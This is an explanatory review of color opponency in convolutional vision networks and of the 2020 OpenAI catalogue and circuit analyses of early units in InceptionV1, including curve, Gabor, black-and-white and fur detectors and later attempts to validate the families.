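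Double opponency also helps when the lighting changes. *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* explains that hue usually changes abruptly at an object's boundary, while illumination changes slowly across a scene. Redder light affects the center and surround of a double-opponent cell alike, and ideally the two effects cancel.

The human retina has three types of cone, most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. Opponent cells further along the visual pathway compare L with M, loosely called the red–green axis, and S with L and M together, the blue–yellow axis. In 1966, Russell De Valois and colleagues recorded opponent cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus of a primate, whose color preferences seemed to match pure red, green, blue and yellow. In 1984, Andrew Derrington and colleagues found that the axes follow differences between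 cone responses, which do not line up with those four hues.

Image statistics can produce both sets of colors. In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) simulated cone responses to 503 photographs. Principal component analysis gave a brightness axis and the two cone-opponent axes. The brightness axis had more than ten times as much variance as either color axis. After equalizing the variances, they fitted a sparse code with six elements and no negative coefficients. The elements converged to black, white, red, green, blue and yellow. Their model treated each pixel separately, so it accounts for preferred colors but not for how a filter arranges them in space.

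### How many units depend on color

In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk ran color and grayscale versions of photographs through VGG-19, a classifier with 16 convolutional layers. For each unit, they computed the difference between its average responses to the two versions. They called a unit color-sensitive if this difference exceeded two standard deviations of the differences in its layer. About 7.1% of the units in each layer met this threshold, with small variations.

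The threshold largely determines that figure. In a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, about 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from zero, however strongly the layer depends on color. The average size of the difference is more informative, and it fell with depth. Engilberge and colleagues also showed the network 100 images, each of a single uniform hue. Most color-sensitive units preferred one or two hues, but some did not respond to any of the images, presumably because they needed a shape or texture.

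*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) measured the color selectivity of each unit in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 of the image crops that excited it most, giving more weight to crops with stronger responses. The average is colored if the crops share a color and grayish if their colors vary. The selectivity index is the angle between the main direction of color variation in this average and the gray axis, divided by 90°, so it runs from 0 to 1. By this measure, 40% of units in the first layer were color-selective, 30% in the second and about 20% in the deeper layers.

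A second version of the index uses responses instead of averaged pictures. Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, give it as

CSI = 1 − Σ w′ / Σ w,

where w is the unit's response to one of its top crops in color and w′ its response to the same crop in grayscale. If the responses add up to 80 in color and 20 in grayscale, the index is 0.75. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) treats values above 0.25 as highly selective and values below 0.1 as practically colorblind.

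The measured share of color units depends on the method, even for a single network. The VGG-M shares given above have a mean of about 22% when weighted by layer size. According to Flachot's *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Rafegas and Vanrell's 2018 paper put the mean for VGG-M at 32%.

The color-selective units in VGG-M favored the colors common in ImageNet, which Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues describe as biased toward grayish, orangish and bluish tones. Some units preferred two roughly opposite hues, usually red and cyan, blue and yellow, or magenta and green. Rafegas and Vanrell counted these as double-opponent. Harris, Mihai and Hare objected in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) that such a unit may simply respond to both colors, and that showing opponency requires finding a stimulus that inhibits it.

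Color also mattered for VGG-M's accuracy. Its top-5 error on a set of ImageNet photographs rose from 10.1% to 26.4% when the photographs were converted to grayscale. Part of that rise may be because the network was trained on color images.

### Color axes in AlexNet and later networks

Alban Flachot and Karl Gegenfurtner studied the first layer of AlexNet in *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018). They trained 34 new copies of the network and also analyzed an existing one. They used the principal components of the pixel colors in the training images as coordinates, which gave one brightness axis and two color axes. They measured the preferred direction of each of the 96 first-layer filters in this space, and called a filter a color filter if its direction lay within 45° of the plane of the two color axes.

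About half of the filters met this criterion. The color filters clustered around the two color axes, but so loosely that the clusters were visible only when Flachot and Gegenfurtner pooled all 35 copies. They compared this clustering with cells in the primate thalamus. AlexNet's split between color and gray halves was stronger than chance in 32 of the 35 copies. Copies with a cleaner split tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied by less than 0.5% across all copies.

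Simple test images were less suitable for deeper layers. In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) therefore searched 1.2 million training images for the patch that most excited each unit in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They divided each patch into segments and recolored one segment at a time, without changing its pattern of light and dark.

Most color units in the first layer of the VGG networks, where filters cover only 3 × 3 pixels, preferred a single hue across the whole receptive field. Double-opponent units were common in AlexNet's first layer and in the fourth layer of the VGG networks. Flachot attributes this to receptive field size, since units in both layers cover about 10 pixels or more, enough to compare neighboring colors. InceptionV1's first-layer filters cover 7 pixels, which is between these two sizes.

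Preferred hues varied widely in the early layers of each network and narrowed to a blue–orange axis in the deep layers. The macaque visual system shows nearly the opposite progression, from two axes in the lateral geniculate nucleus to a wider range in V1 and no preferred axis in V2. However, Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) reported a wide range of hues beyond the first layer in *Color Representation in CNNs* and likened it to V2, so the two groups disagree about how hue preferences change with depth.

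*Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) applied the response-based index to a convolutional version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. The share of color-selective units was slightly lower than in object classifiers. The hues these units preferred correlated with the hues in ImageNet at 0.965, but the top crops also came from ImageNet, which may explain some of the match.

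### Opponency in networks with a bottleneck

Harris and colleagues tested for inhibition directly. They adapted a network that Jack Lindsey and colleagues had designed as a model of the retina and cortex, and gave it color images. Its second convolutional layer is a bottleneck with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units, followed by zero to four more convolutional layers. Harris and colleagues trained ten copies of each of the 30 designs on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories.

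Each unit's response to an all-black image served as its baseline. A unit counted as color-opponent if some hues raised its response above the baseline and others lowered it. The test images for hue were flat and fully saturated, one for each degree of the color wheel. A unit counted as spatially opponent if some gray stripes raised its response above the baseline and others lowered it, as their angle, width and position varied. A unit that passed both tests counted as double-opponent.

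This definition differs slightly from the physiological one. The blue–yellow edge filter in the earlier table outputs zero for every flat color and every pattern of gray stripes, so the test would class it as unresponsive, even though it responds to color differences between places. Flachot raised a related objection, that the stripes contained no color contrast.

In networks with a one-unit bottleneck, nearly all units in the bottleneck layer were color-opponent. The share of color-opponent units fell in the next layer and rose again in the one after. Harris and colleagues suggested that the bottleneck compresses color into an efficient code, which the next layer passes on. Layers did not specialize in this way in networks with wide bottlenecks. Most color-opponent units were also spatially opponent.

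Before training, the hues that most excited and most inhibited each unit lay at the six extremes of the RGB system: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. Training reduced the share of units that preferred red, yellow, cyan or blue and increased the share that preferred green or magenta. Green against magenta became the main opponent axis. Deeper networks had more units excited by blue and inhibited by yellow, red or green, especially when the bottleneck was narrow. In wide, shallow networks, some units responded most to in-between hues such as orange-red, which suggests a less linear color code.

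The peaks at the six extremes follow partly from the choice of test images. Between neighboring extremes, such as red and yellow, only one channel changes, and it changes steadily. A unit that computes a weighted sum of the channels must therefore respond most at one of the extremes, even if its weights point in a direction between two of them. The preference for green and magenta does result from training, but the test cannot locate the axis precisely.

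Untrained networks never showed opponency of either kind. This result is weaker evidence that opponency is learned than it seems, because if all biases start at zero, the baseline is also zero and the ReLU prevents any response from falling below it. Another control used random weights with the same mean and variance as a trained network's. Some units were then opponent, but the pattern across layers did not appear, so that pattern depended on training.

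### Image statistics, architecture and color encoding

Harris and colleagues repeated the experiment with other images and encodings, for a total of 2,490 networks.

| Training images | Result |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in grayscale | Spatial opponency remained, with a similar pattern across layers |
| CIFAR-10 with the color channels shuffled at random | Most color opponency disappeared, but spatial opponency remained |
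| CIFAR-10 with every hue rotated by 90° | The main preferences moved to the RGB extremes closest to a 90° rotation, and the orange-red preference moved by exactly 90°, to green |
| CIFAR-10 in CIELAB, which encodes lightness, green–red and blue–yellow | The pattern across layers was nearly identical, and most units preferred or opposed green or blue |
| CIFAR-10 cut into squares and rearranged | Both kinds of opponency fell somewhat |
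| Photographs of house numbers | Spatial opponency was common, but color opponency was lower |
| ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels | Opponency was less common, and the pattern across layers appeared only partially, with the narrowest bottlenecks |
| Natural scenes in six categories | Opponency was much more common than with ImageNet |

The shuffled-channel result is the clearest evidence that color opponency depends on the training images. Shuffling kept each image's pixel values, but a network could no longer learn which channel was red or associate a color with a category. The house-number result supports the same conclusion, since color does little to distinguish a 3 from an 8. The rotated-hue result shows that the units' preferred colors change with the colors in the training images, and the CIELAB result shows that opponency doesn't require RGB input.

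Color encoding still affects which axis a network appears to use. Harris and colleagues noted that the opponent axes of their units follow the input channels, much as those of early visual cells in primates follow the cones. Architecture influences how many units become opponent and in which layer. The ImageNet result is hard to interpret because those networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy, and it provides little evidence about a capable classifier such as InceptionV1.

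Later work found opponent axes in networks trained without category labels. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) covers networks that learn to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. The theory predicts first-layer filters that are waves in one of three uncorrelated channels (brightness, blue–yellow and red–green), and networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 learned such filters. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Arias and colleagues on the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses pictures. Using flat colored patches, they found a brightness axis and two opponent color axes. One of the color channels also carried information about shape.

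However, opponent axes do not guarantee human-like color vision. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) compared more than 50 trained networks against human color thresholds, the smallest color differences that people can detect. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* describes the match as weak for every type of network. Networks trained without labels consistently came closer to human thresholds than those trained with labels.

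## The 2020 catalogue of 1,056 early units

The color studies scored each unit on a single property. In 2020, Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI instead went through all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, judged what each one responds to, and sorted them into families.

### The dispute over single units

Researchers disagreed at the time about whether individual units meant anything. Several groups had reported units for eyes, heads or cars. Some researchers argued instead that networks rely mainly on texture, local detail or patterns people cannot see. Others argued that interpretable units matter less than the rest, or that the interpretations were mistaken. Olah's slides for a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, listed four skeptical papers. In one, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on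 shape. In another, Ari Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity for one category was a poor predictor of its importance to the network's accuracy.

Part of the dispute was about words. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs' heads might detect heads, snouts, or a kind of fur that grows mainly on heads. Olah and colleagues noted that people often lacked clear terms to distinguish an object detector from a detector of a texture that correlates with the object.

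Their essay *Zoom In* (March 2020) answered the skeptics with three claims about features, circuits and universality. They called the claims deliberately speculative and modeled them on three statements about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of the statements survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

The claim about features is that they are the basic elements of a network, that people can study them rigorously, and that they correspond to directions. Take the responses of a layer's n units at one position of the image and write them as a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ). A direction is a list of n weights d, and the value of the feature is

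d · a = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ.

A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. If three units have responses (2, 5, 1), the direction (0, 1, 0) gives the middle unit's response, 5, while (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives 2, a mixture of the other two. Olah and colleagues mostly studied single units because these were usually understandable. But they knew of polysemantic units, and their claim allows for them because a meaningful direction may be a mixture of units. A catalogue of units depends on the narrower assumption that most meaningful directions are single units.

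"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claimed that the weights between features form small networks, called circuits, that a person can read as algorithms. Most of the circuits it studied had fewer than a dozen features. It argued that claims about a circuit are easy to falsify, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a 50-layer residual network, but called this evidence anecdotal. If universality holds, a catalogue of one network could be the beginning of a "periodic table of visual features". Otherwise, researchers would have to start again with every new network they cared about.

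The catalogue was a practical step toward reading circuits. In his slides, Olah compared a network to a program whose variable names are missing, since nobody can read its weights without knowing what the units detect. Polysemantic units make the weights much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

The early layers were the easiest to start with because they have fewer units and are only a few layers from the pixels. The catalogue appeared in a series of short articles in the online journal Distill, whose editors described the series as "early stage exploratory research".

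### How the team sorted the units

The project grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time thinking about every unit in InceptionV1. For each early unit, the team drew on four main kinds of evidence: a feature visualization, the photographs that activated the unit, its weights from the layer below, and the units in the next layer that used its output. They then grouped units that seemed to detect the same pattern in different orientations, colors or sizes. Their diagrams showed each unit as its feature visualization instead of its number, for the same reason that programmers prefer descriptive variable names. They warned that the picture does not capture everything a unit does.

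A few units became the subject of whole articles, while many got only a few minutes of attention. The team described the families as ad hoc, human-defined groups. They suspected that some reflected real divisions in the network, but had little confidence in others or kept them mainly for convenience.

The curve detectors in mixed3b show what a thorough investigation involved. These units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues set out seven kinds of evidence for this description:

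1. Images optimized to excite the units contain curves.
2. Photographs that excite them strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and weaker responses come from imperfect or slightly turned curves.
3. Drawn curves excite them near the expected angle, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly.
4. When an experimenter gradually rotates a photograph, one unit's response fades as that of the next unit in the family rises.
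5. The weights from the layer below form a recognizable method for detecting curves.
6. Units in the next layer use the output to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
7. Weights that a person sets by hand, following the same method, produce similar responses.

Most of the catalogue relies on the kinds of evidence in items 1, 2, 5 and 6. The rotation test in item 4 is especially relevant to families because it shows directly that several units detect rotated copies of one pattern. Without it, the team had to judge by eye whether two units belonged to the same family.

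Even for a well-studied family like curve detectors, researchers had to choose which units to include. Olah and colleagues left out units for lines and sharp corners. They also left out units for circles, spirals and S-shapes, although these respond to curves too. The catalogue placed several of the excluded units in neighboring families.

### The families in each layer

Complete counts for every family are hard to find outside the team's downloadable files, but later publications give some of them. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reported 28 Gabor units in conv2d0, and the newsletter Dynamically Typed reported in 2020 that Gabor and color-contrast units together make up 85% of that layer. *Branch Specialization* gives counts for two groups of units in the mixed layers, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert and colleagues,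 2021) gives a count of the high-low frequency detectors.

| Layer | Units | Main families | Known counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor, color contrast | 28 Gabor; about 26 color contrast; about 10 uncategorized |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Gabor, complex Gabor, color contrast, low frequency, color, multicolor, hatch | – |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures, color contrast, color center-surround | about 48 line units |
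| mixed3a | 256 | curves, small circles and eyes, triangles, black-and-white, high-low frequency, fur precursors | 9 black-and-white; 15 high-low frequency |
| mixed3b | 480 | boundaries, curves and shapes made from them, fur, early heads, color center-surround | 30 curve-related |

The team found the Gabor and color-contrast units in conv2d0 messier than those in other networks. They suspected that too little of the gradient had reached the first layer during training, a problem InceptionV1's designers had tried to prevent with two extra classifiers. InceptionV1 predates the widespread use of batch normalization, which keeps each layer's activity in a standard range, and of Adam, which adapts the training step size for each weight. Both make deep networks easier to train. A later version of InceptionV1 with batch normalization has crisper filters, which fits the explanation, but the team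 said they had no way of knowing whether it was right.

The most notable family in conv2d1 is the complex Gabor units. Like the energy model of complex cells, they respond to an edge at a particular angle whichever side is dark, and they tolerate small shifts in its position. They do this by combining conv2d0 units that respond to opposite arrangements of light and dark. The shifts must be small because a conv2d1 unit receives input from a region only 11 pixels wide. Other units in this layer detect color contrast in a less position-dependent way, coarse patterns of light and dark, or hatched texture.

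The first detectors for simple shapes appear in conv2d2. About a quarter of its units are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to the short parallel stripes of a Gabor pattern. Other units respond to tiny curves, corners, or lines that spread apart, and one responds to a very small circle. Color center-surround units respond most to one color in the middle and another around it. Several families respond to textures, including coarse, fine and hatched ones, and a handful of units respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive field. The shape names describe what excites a unit most, but other patterns can excite it too. A tiny-curve unit, for example, responds moderately to part of a curve.

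Families become much more varied in mixed3a, which has fuller curve detectors, small-circle units and high-low frequency detectors. Some of the small-circle units respond to eyes, and the high-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smoother content on the other. The layer also has black-and-white units, which respond where color is absent. Earlier color-contrast units mostly compare nearly complementary colors, such as blue and yellow, but from mixed3a onward the network also compares color with gray. Almost all the large weights into one black-and-white unit are negative and come from color units, so any strong color suppresses its response. The team suggested that such units could identify black-and-white photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others.

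The triangle detectors in mixed3a show why the team examined the connections between units as well as feature visualizations. The visualizations of these units contain triangles, and their weights combine lines from conv2d2 at suitable angles. But the next layer often seems to use them just to detect several edges at once, or together with many other units to find convex outlines. The name "triangle" therefore describes what activates these units most strongly better than it describes how the network uses them.

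Units in mixed3b range from simple color center-surrounds to detectors for parts of animals. Boundary detectors combine edges with changes in color and texture to mark where an object ends. Several families build on curves to detect shapes such as circles, spirals, S-shapes and divots (small notches). Another of these curve-based families is "evolutes", the team's name for units that respond to curves facing away from the center. Oriented fur detectors respond to fur that parts in a certain direction, like hair on a head. The team thought this family might be specific to ImageNet because the dataset has many breeds of dog. The layer also has eye detectors and crude detectors for very small heads.

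Many mixed3b units did not fit any of these families. Some seemed to be a step toward detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things, so the team could not describe them as either a simple pattern or part of an object.

### Checks on the team's judgment

In his slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage of early vision. At 80% coverage, more than 200 of the 1,056 early units would not be covered. He gave no criterion for counting a unit as understood, so another group could not reproduce the estimate.

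The team also published no measure of agreement between raters. A common one is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items that two people independently put in the same category and pₑ is the share they would match by chance. If two people agreed on 80% of units and chance alone would give 20%, kappa would be 0.75. A test like this could have shown which families an outsider would recognize and which depended on the team's habits. Everyone who worked on the catalogue belonged to one group and shared its ideas about what to expect, including the expectation that features come in families.

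The team made their work unusually easy to check. They released the category of every unit as data files, and readers could click on a unit to see its weights to the 50 units most strongly connected to it in the layers below and above. Readers could therefore look for counterexamples instead of relying on the diagrams the team had chosen. This helps them find errors about individual units more than it helps them judge the choice of categories.

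A result from *Branch Specialization* gives some families firmer support. All nine black-and-white units in mixed3a are in the 5 × 5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. If the nine units were scattered at random, the probability of this would be

(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248),

or about 1 in 400 million. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related units are in the 5 × 5 branch, which has 96 of 480 units, and the probability is below 1 in 10²⁰. The team had sorted units by what they respond to, so an arbitrary grouping would be unlikely to match a division in the network's wiring this closely.

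But the match does not validate every family. The curve-related units span several families, so their shared location is better evidence for the broad group than for distinctions within it, such as that between spirals and circles. Filter size could also explain part of the pattern, because larger filters may suit curves better. Voss and colleagues replied that the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a has no curve units and that of mixed3b has no color units, although the two layers contain similar features. The sorting was also probably not blind, because InceptionV1 stacks its branches in a fixed order and a unit's number therefore reveals its branch.

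### Automatic labels and the whisker unit

Network Dissection (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) labels units without requiring anyone to interpret them. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked and named colors, textures, objects, parts of objects and other concepts. A program finds the regions of each image where a unit responds strongly and compares them with the regions marked for each concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The procedure is repeatable and works on many networks, and Zhou and colleagues applied it to AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and others.

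The OpenAI team thought it worked poorly for early layers. In mixed3b, it weakly matched many apparent curve, divot, boundary and eye detectors to other concepts, often objects that such an early unit was unlikely to detect. The best match for unit 372 was "cat", but the team concluded from the unit's pictures that it detects whiskers pointing left.

Suppose a unit responds to 300 pixels of whiskers in a photograph where the cat covers 6,000 pixels. All 300 pixels lie inside the cat, so the score for "cat" is 300/6,000, or 0.05. That low score can still be the highest if nobody has marked whiskers as a separate concept. A person can invent a new name when no existing one fits, which helps in layers whose features have no everyday names. But the new name may fit only the examples on the screen, and "left-pointing whiskers" is itself the team's interpretation of one unit.

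### Attempts to recover the families automatically

Dey and colleagues later looked for the same structure in conv2d0 and conv2d1 with less human sorting. They searched for tuning dimensions, which are properties of an image that account for much of the variation in a group of units. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the responses of all 64 units in a layer at one random position in each photograph. They then reduced these responses to a few components, generated images for points along each component, and looked for what changed from one end to the other.

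The first test of the method used 28 artificial Gabor filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. Independent component analysis, which Bell and Sejnowski had applied to photographs, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis did not recover angle, possibly because its components must be perpendicular to one another. Two other techniques recovered none of the properties.

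For the real layers, Dey and colleagues used the catalogue to predict seven dimensions: the frequency, angle and phase of Gabor units, and four color contrasts (green–purple, orange–blue, green–red and blue–red). Independent component analysis with 16 components found all seven in both conv2d0 and conv2d1. Principal component analysis missed green–red contrast in both layers and Gabor frequency in conv2d0.

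This supports the idea that orientation, frequency and color organize the first two layers, but it does not test the boundaries between families. The predictions came from the catalogue, and Dey and colleagues still had to interpret the generated images by eye. They acknowledged that they had no quantitative measure of success and that people tend to notice the changes they expect. They made no predictions for several conv2d1 families, including the multicolor and hatch units. They did not study later layers because doing so would have taken longer and they had no clear predictions for them.

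*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) presented a system for automatically grouping units that detect the same concept and showing how the groups interact. InceptionV1 was one of its example networks. Grouping by concept is slightly different from finding families, because units in the same family can respond to different things, such as vertical and horizontal lines.

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Liv Gorton treated two features as related if rotating or mirroring the image turns one into the other. She made 32 versions of each ImageNet photograph, at 16 angles with and without a mirror flip, and recorded the mixed3b responses at matching points. She then trained a small network to learn features that could predict the responses to all 32 versions from the responses to the original alone.

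Each learned feature has a long list of numbers divided into 32 blocks, one for each version of the image. Rotating a feature amounts to shifting its blocks around a circle, and mirroring it swaps and reverses them. Gorton scored the similarity of features i and j as

Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g(fⱼ)),

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two lists, g is any of the 32 rotations and reflections, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. With only four rotations and one number per block, a feature (1, 0, 0, 0) and its quarter-turn copy (0, 1, 0, 0) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0. Shifting the second list by one place makes them identical, so their score is 1.

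Gorton plotted the features on a map that places similar ones close together, and they formed clusters that largely matched the 2020 families. Some families could also be told apart from the blocks, without looking at pictures. The pattern in a line feature's blocks repeated after half a turn, as a line itself does, whereas a curve feature's pattern repeated only after a full turn.

Some boundaries remained gradual. One cluster contained both divots and corners and ranged from rounded to angular shapes, so any dividing line within it would be partly arbitrary. Gorton judged the match to the catalogue by eye, without scoring it. Her features are directions that combine many units, so they do not confirm where the team placed each unit. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, she had already found that one uncategorized unit, number 44 in conv2d1, mixes brightness gradients, color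 contrast and complex Gabor features.

Gorton also made a similar map with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which learns features from mixed3b without any rotated copies. This map showed structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were much less distinct. The clear clusters in the other map therefore depend at least partly on deciding in advance that rotated and mirrored copies belong together. The OpenAI team had used a similar rule when they sorted the units by hand.

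## How units are built from the layer below, 2020–2021

If the units in a family detect rotated copies of one pattern, the weights that build them should be rotated copies too. The OpenAI team checked this by examining the weights between neighboring layers.

### Weights as numbers and maps

The filters in conv2d1 are 1 × 1, so a single weight connects each conv2d0 unit to each conv2d1 unit, and the layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. The filters in conv2d2 are 3 × 3, so nine weights connect each pair of units. These weights form a map of where the lower unit's response raises or lowers the upper unit's response. Because the ReLU prevents the lower unit's output from being negative, a positive weight can only excite the upper unit and a negative weight can only inhibit it.

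The layer conv2d2 alone has 64 × 192 = 12,288 of these maps. To decide which to read, the team ranked a unit's inputs by the size of their maps, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and began with the largest.

The bottleneck channels in mixed3a and mixed3b are often polysemantic, so the team read the expanded weights between the wider layers on either side. In the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a, which has 16 bottleneck channels, the expanded weight from conv2d2 unit i to mixed3a unit j at position p is

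Eⱼᵢ(p) = Σₖ Vⱼₖ(p) Uₖᵢ,

where k runs over the bottleneck channels, Uₖᵢ is the weight from unit i into channel k, and Vⱼₖ(p) is the weight from channel k to unit j at position p. The result is one 5 × 5 map for each of the 192 inputs, although all 192 are mixtures of the same 16 maps. In practice, according to *Visualizing Weights*, the team usually obtained expanded weights by computing gradients through the network with each nonlinear step left out or replaced by the closest linear one.

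Leaving out the ReLU in the bottleneck can introduce errors. Suppose a bottleneck channel computes max(0, a − b), where a and b are the responses of two lower units, and connects to the upper unit with a weight of 1. The expanded weights are 1 for a and −1 for b. If a = 5 and b = 2, the expanded weights and the real network both give 3. If a = 2 and b = 5, the expanded weights give −3, but the real network gives 0.

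Expanded weights can also hide a connection completely. If another bottleneck channel computes max(0, b − a), also with a weight of 1, the two channels together give |a − b|, which is 3 in both cases above. But the expanded weight for a is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the weight for b is −1 + 1 = 0, as if neither lower unit had any effect. *Visualizing Weights* reports a real case in which two opposite inputs to a boundary detector cancel. It suggests computing the gradient for particular photographs instead, or finding the largest gradient that any image can produce.

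### Complex Gabor units

The complex Gabor units in conv2d1 respond to an edge whichever side is dark. Each has positive weights from several conv2d0 Gabor units with similar orientations, including pairs whose filters are negatives of each other. Such pairs are very common in the first layers of trained vision networks.

An idealized example shows why the pairs matter. Take a Gabor unit with a bias of zero and an edge pattern at the angle the unit prefers. As the pattern shifts sideways, its phase φ changes, and the unit's response is max(0, cos φ). This is zero for half of the cycle, from 90° to 270°. A unit with the opposite filter responds as max(0, −cos φ), which fills in the missing half. Adding the two gives

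max(0, cos φ) + max(0, −cos φ) = |cos φ|.

The sum no longer depends on which side is dark, but it still falls to zero at 90° and 270°. Another pair of units, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, contributes |sin φ|, which is largest where |cos φ| is zero.

| Phase φ | One unit | With its negative | With a pair a quarter cycle away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
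| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The square of |cos φ| + |sin φ| is 1 + |sin 2φ|, which lies between 1 and 2, so the total stays between 1 and 1.41. The energy model of complex cells removes this variation by squaring each output before adding. A network without squaring can reduce it by adding more phases. With eight units spaced 45° apart, the largest total is about 8% above the smallest.

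The real units are less regular than this. Their inputs differ somewhat in angle and frequency, their weights are unequal, and many of the Gabor filters in conv2d0 are messy. The example also omits the max pooling between the two layers, which adds some tolerance to shifts. Edge units in conv2d1 also receive negative weights from conv2d0 units that respond most strongly to the perpendicular direction, which makes the edge units more selective for angle.

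### Lines, curves and circles

Units in conv2d2 can combine edges at different places because each 3 × 3 filter covers nine positions spaced four pixels apart in the image. The sketch below simplifies four conv2d2 circuits. Each stroke marks a position where the unit has a positive weight from an edge unit at the stroke's angle.

```
 line        tiny curve     small circle    diverging lines

 .  .  .      .  -  .        /  -  \          \  |  /
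 -  -  -      /  .  \        |  .  |          -  .  -
 .  .  .      .  .  .        \  -  /          /  |  \
```

A line unit adds up edges that continue each other, so it responds more strongly to a long line than to a short stretch of stripes. Tilting the edges at either end gives a unit for tiny curves. The circle and diverging-line units use the same kinds of edge at the same positions, but each edge in one is at 90° to the matching edge in the other. Because all these units add up their inputs, none needs every input to be present, and a fragment of a curve or circle still produces a moderate response.

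Line units also use color. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a horizontal line unit that takes input from color-contrast units. They excite it when the color changes from top to bottom and inhibit it when the color changes from left to right. This holds for all hues, so the line unit responds more strongly to a line that separates any two colors. Other circuits keep the hue but discard the direction. For example, green–purple contrast units at several angles, each with positive weights on a different side, combine into a unit that responds to a green center with a purple surround.

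Units that detect larger circles are built from units that detect larger curves. Small-circle units in mixed3a combine the tiny curve units of conv2d2 with that layer's very small circle unit. Bigger circle units in mixed4a combine the full-sized curve units of mixed3b in the same arrangement. Evolute units combine curves that face outward instead of inward, and this circuit also appears at more than one scale.

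### Triangles, fur and the absence of color

Triangle units in mixed3a combine two kinds of conv2d2 unit: ordinary line detectors and "shifted line" detectors, which respond to a line that is off-center in their receptive fields. The positive weights place lines at three angles around a center. As in the circle circuit, two sides of a triangle can excite the unit without the third. This fits the team's observation that later layers often use triangle units just to detect several edges at once.

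The oriented fur detectors in mixed3b are built the same way but detect texture. Their inputs are the fur precursors of mixed3a, which each respond to fur lying in roughly one direction. The weights place different precursors on different sides, so each detector responds to fur whose directions converge, as they do where hair parts.

Black-and-white units work mainly by inhibition. The team summarized one of these circuits in mixed3a as

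NOT (color 1 OR color 2 OR color 3 …).

A ReLU unit can approximate a black-and-white detector with a positive bias and negative weights from color units. In an invented example, the bias is 1 and the weight from every color unit is −1. In a gray region, all the color units output 0, so the black-and-white unit outputs 1. If a red unit outputs 0.8, the result drops to 0.2. If a blue unit also outputs 0.5, the sum is −0.3 and the output is 0. One unit can therefore exclude many colors without a separate positive input for gray.

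Unit 208 in mixed3b combines several mixed3a units that compare black and white with color. Its largest weights come from units with fairly complicated meanings, but multiplying through a layer gives expanded weights from conv2d2 with a simpler pattern, in which color in the center inhibits the unit.

### What the curve detectors respond to

The team studied the ten curve detectors in mixed3b in more detail than any other early family. In the rotation test, each unit's response was roughly bell-shaped around its preferred angle. For unit 379, the sum before the ReLU was near zero for curves about 45° from that angle and most negative for curves further away. The ten units leave some gaps between their preferred angles. "Double curve" units partly fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later found additional features there.

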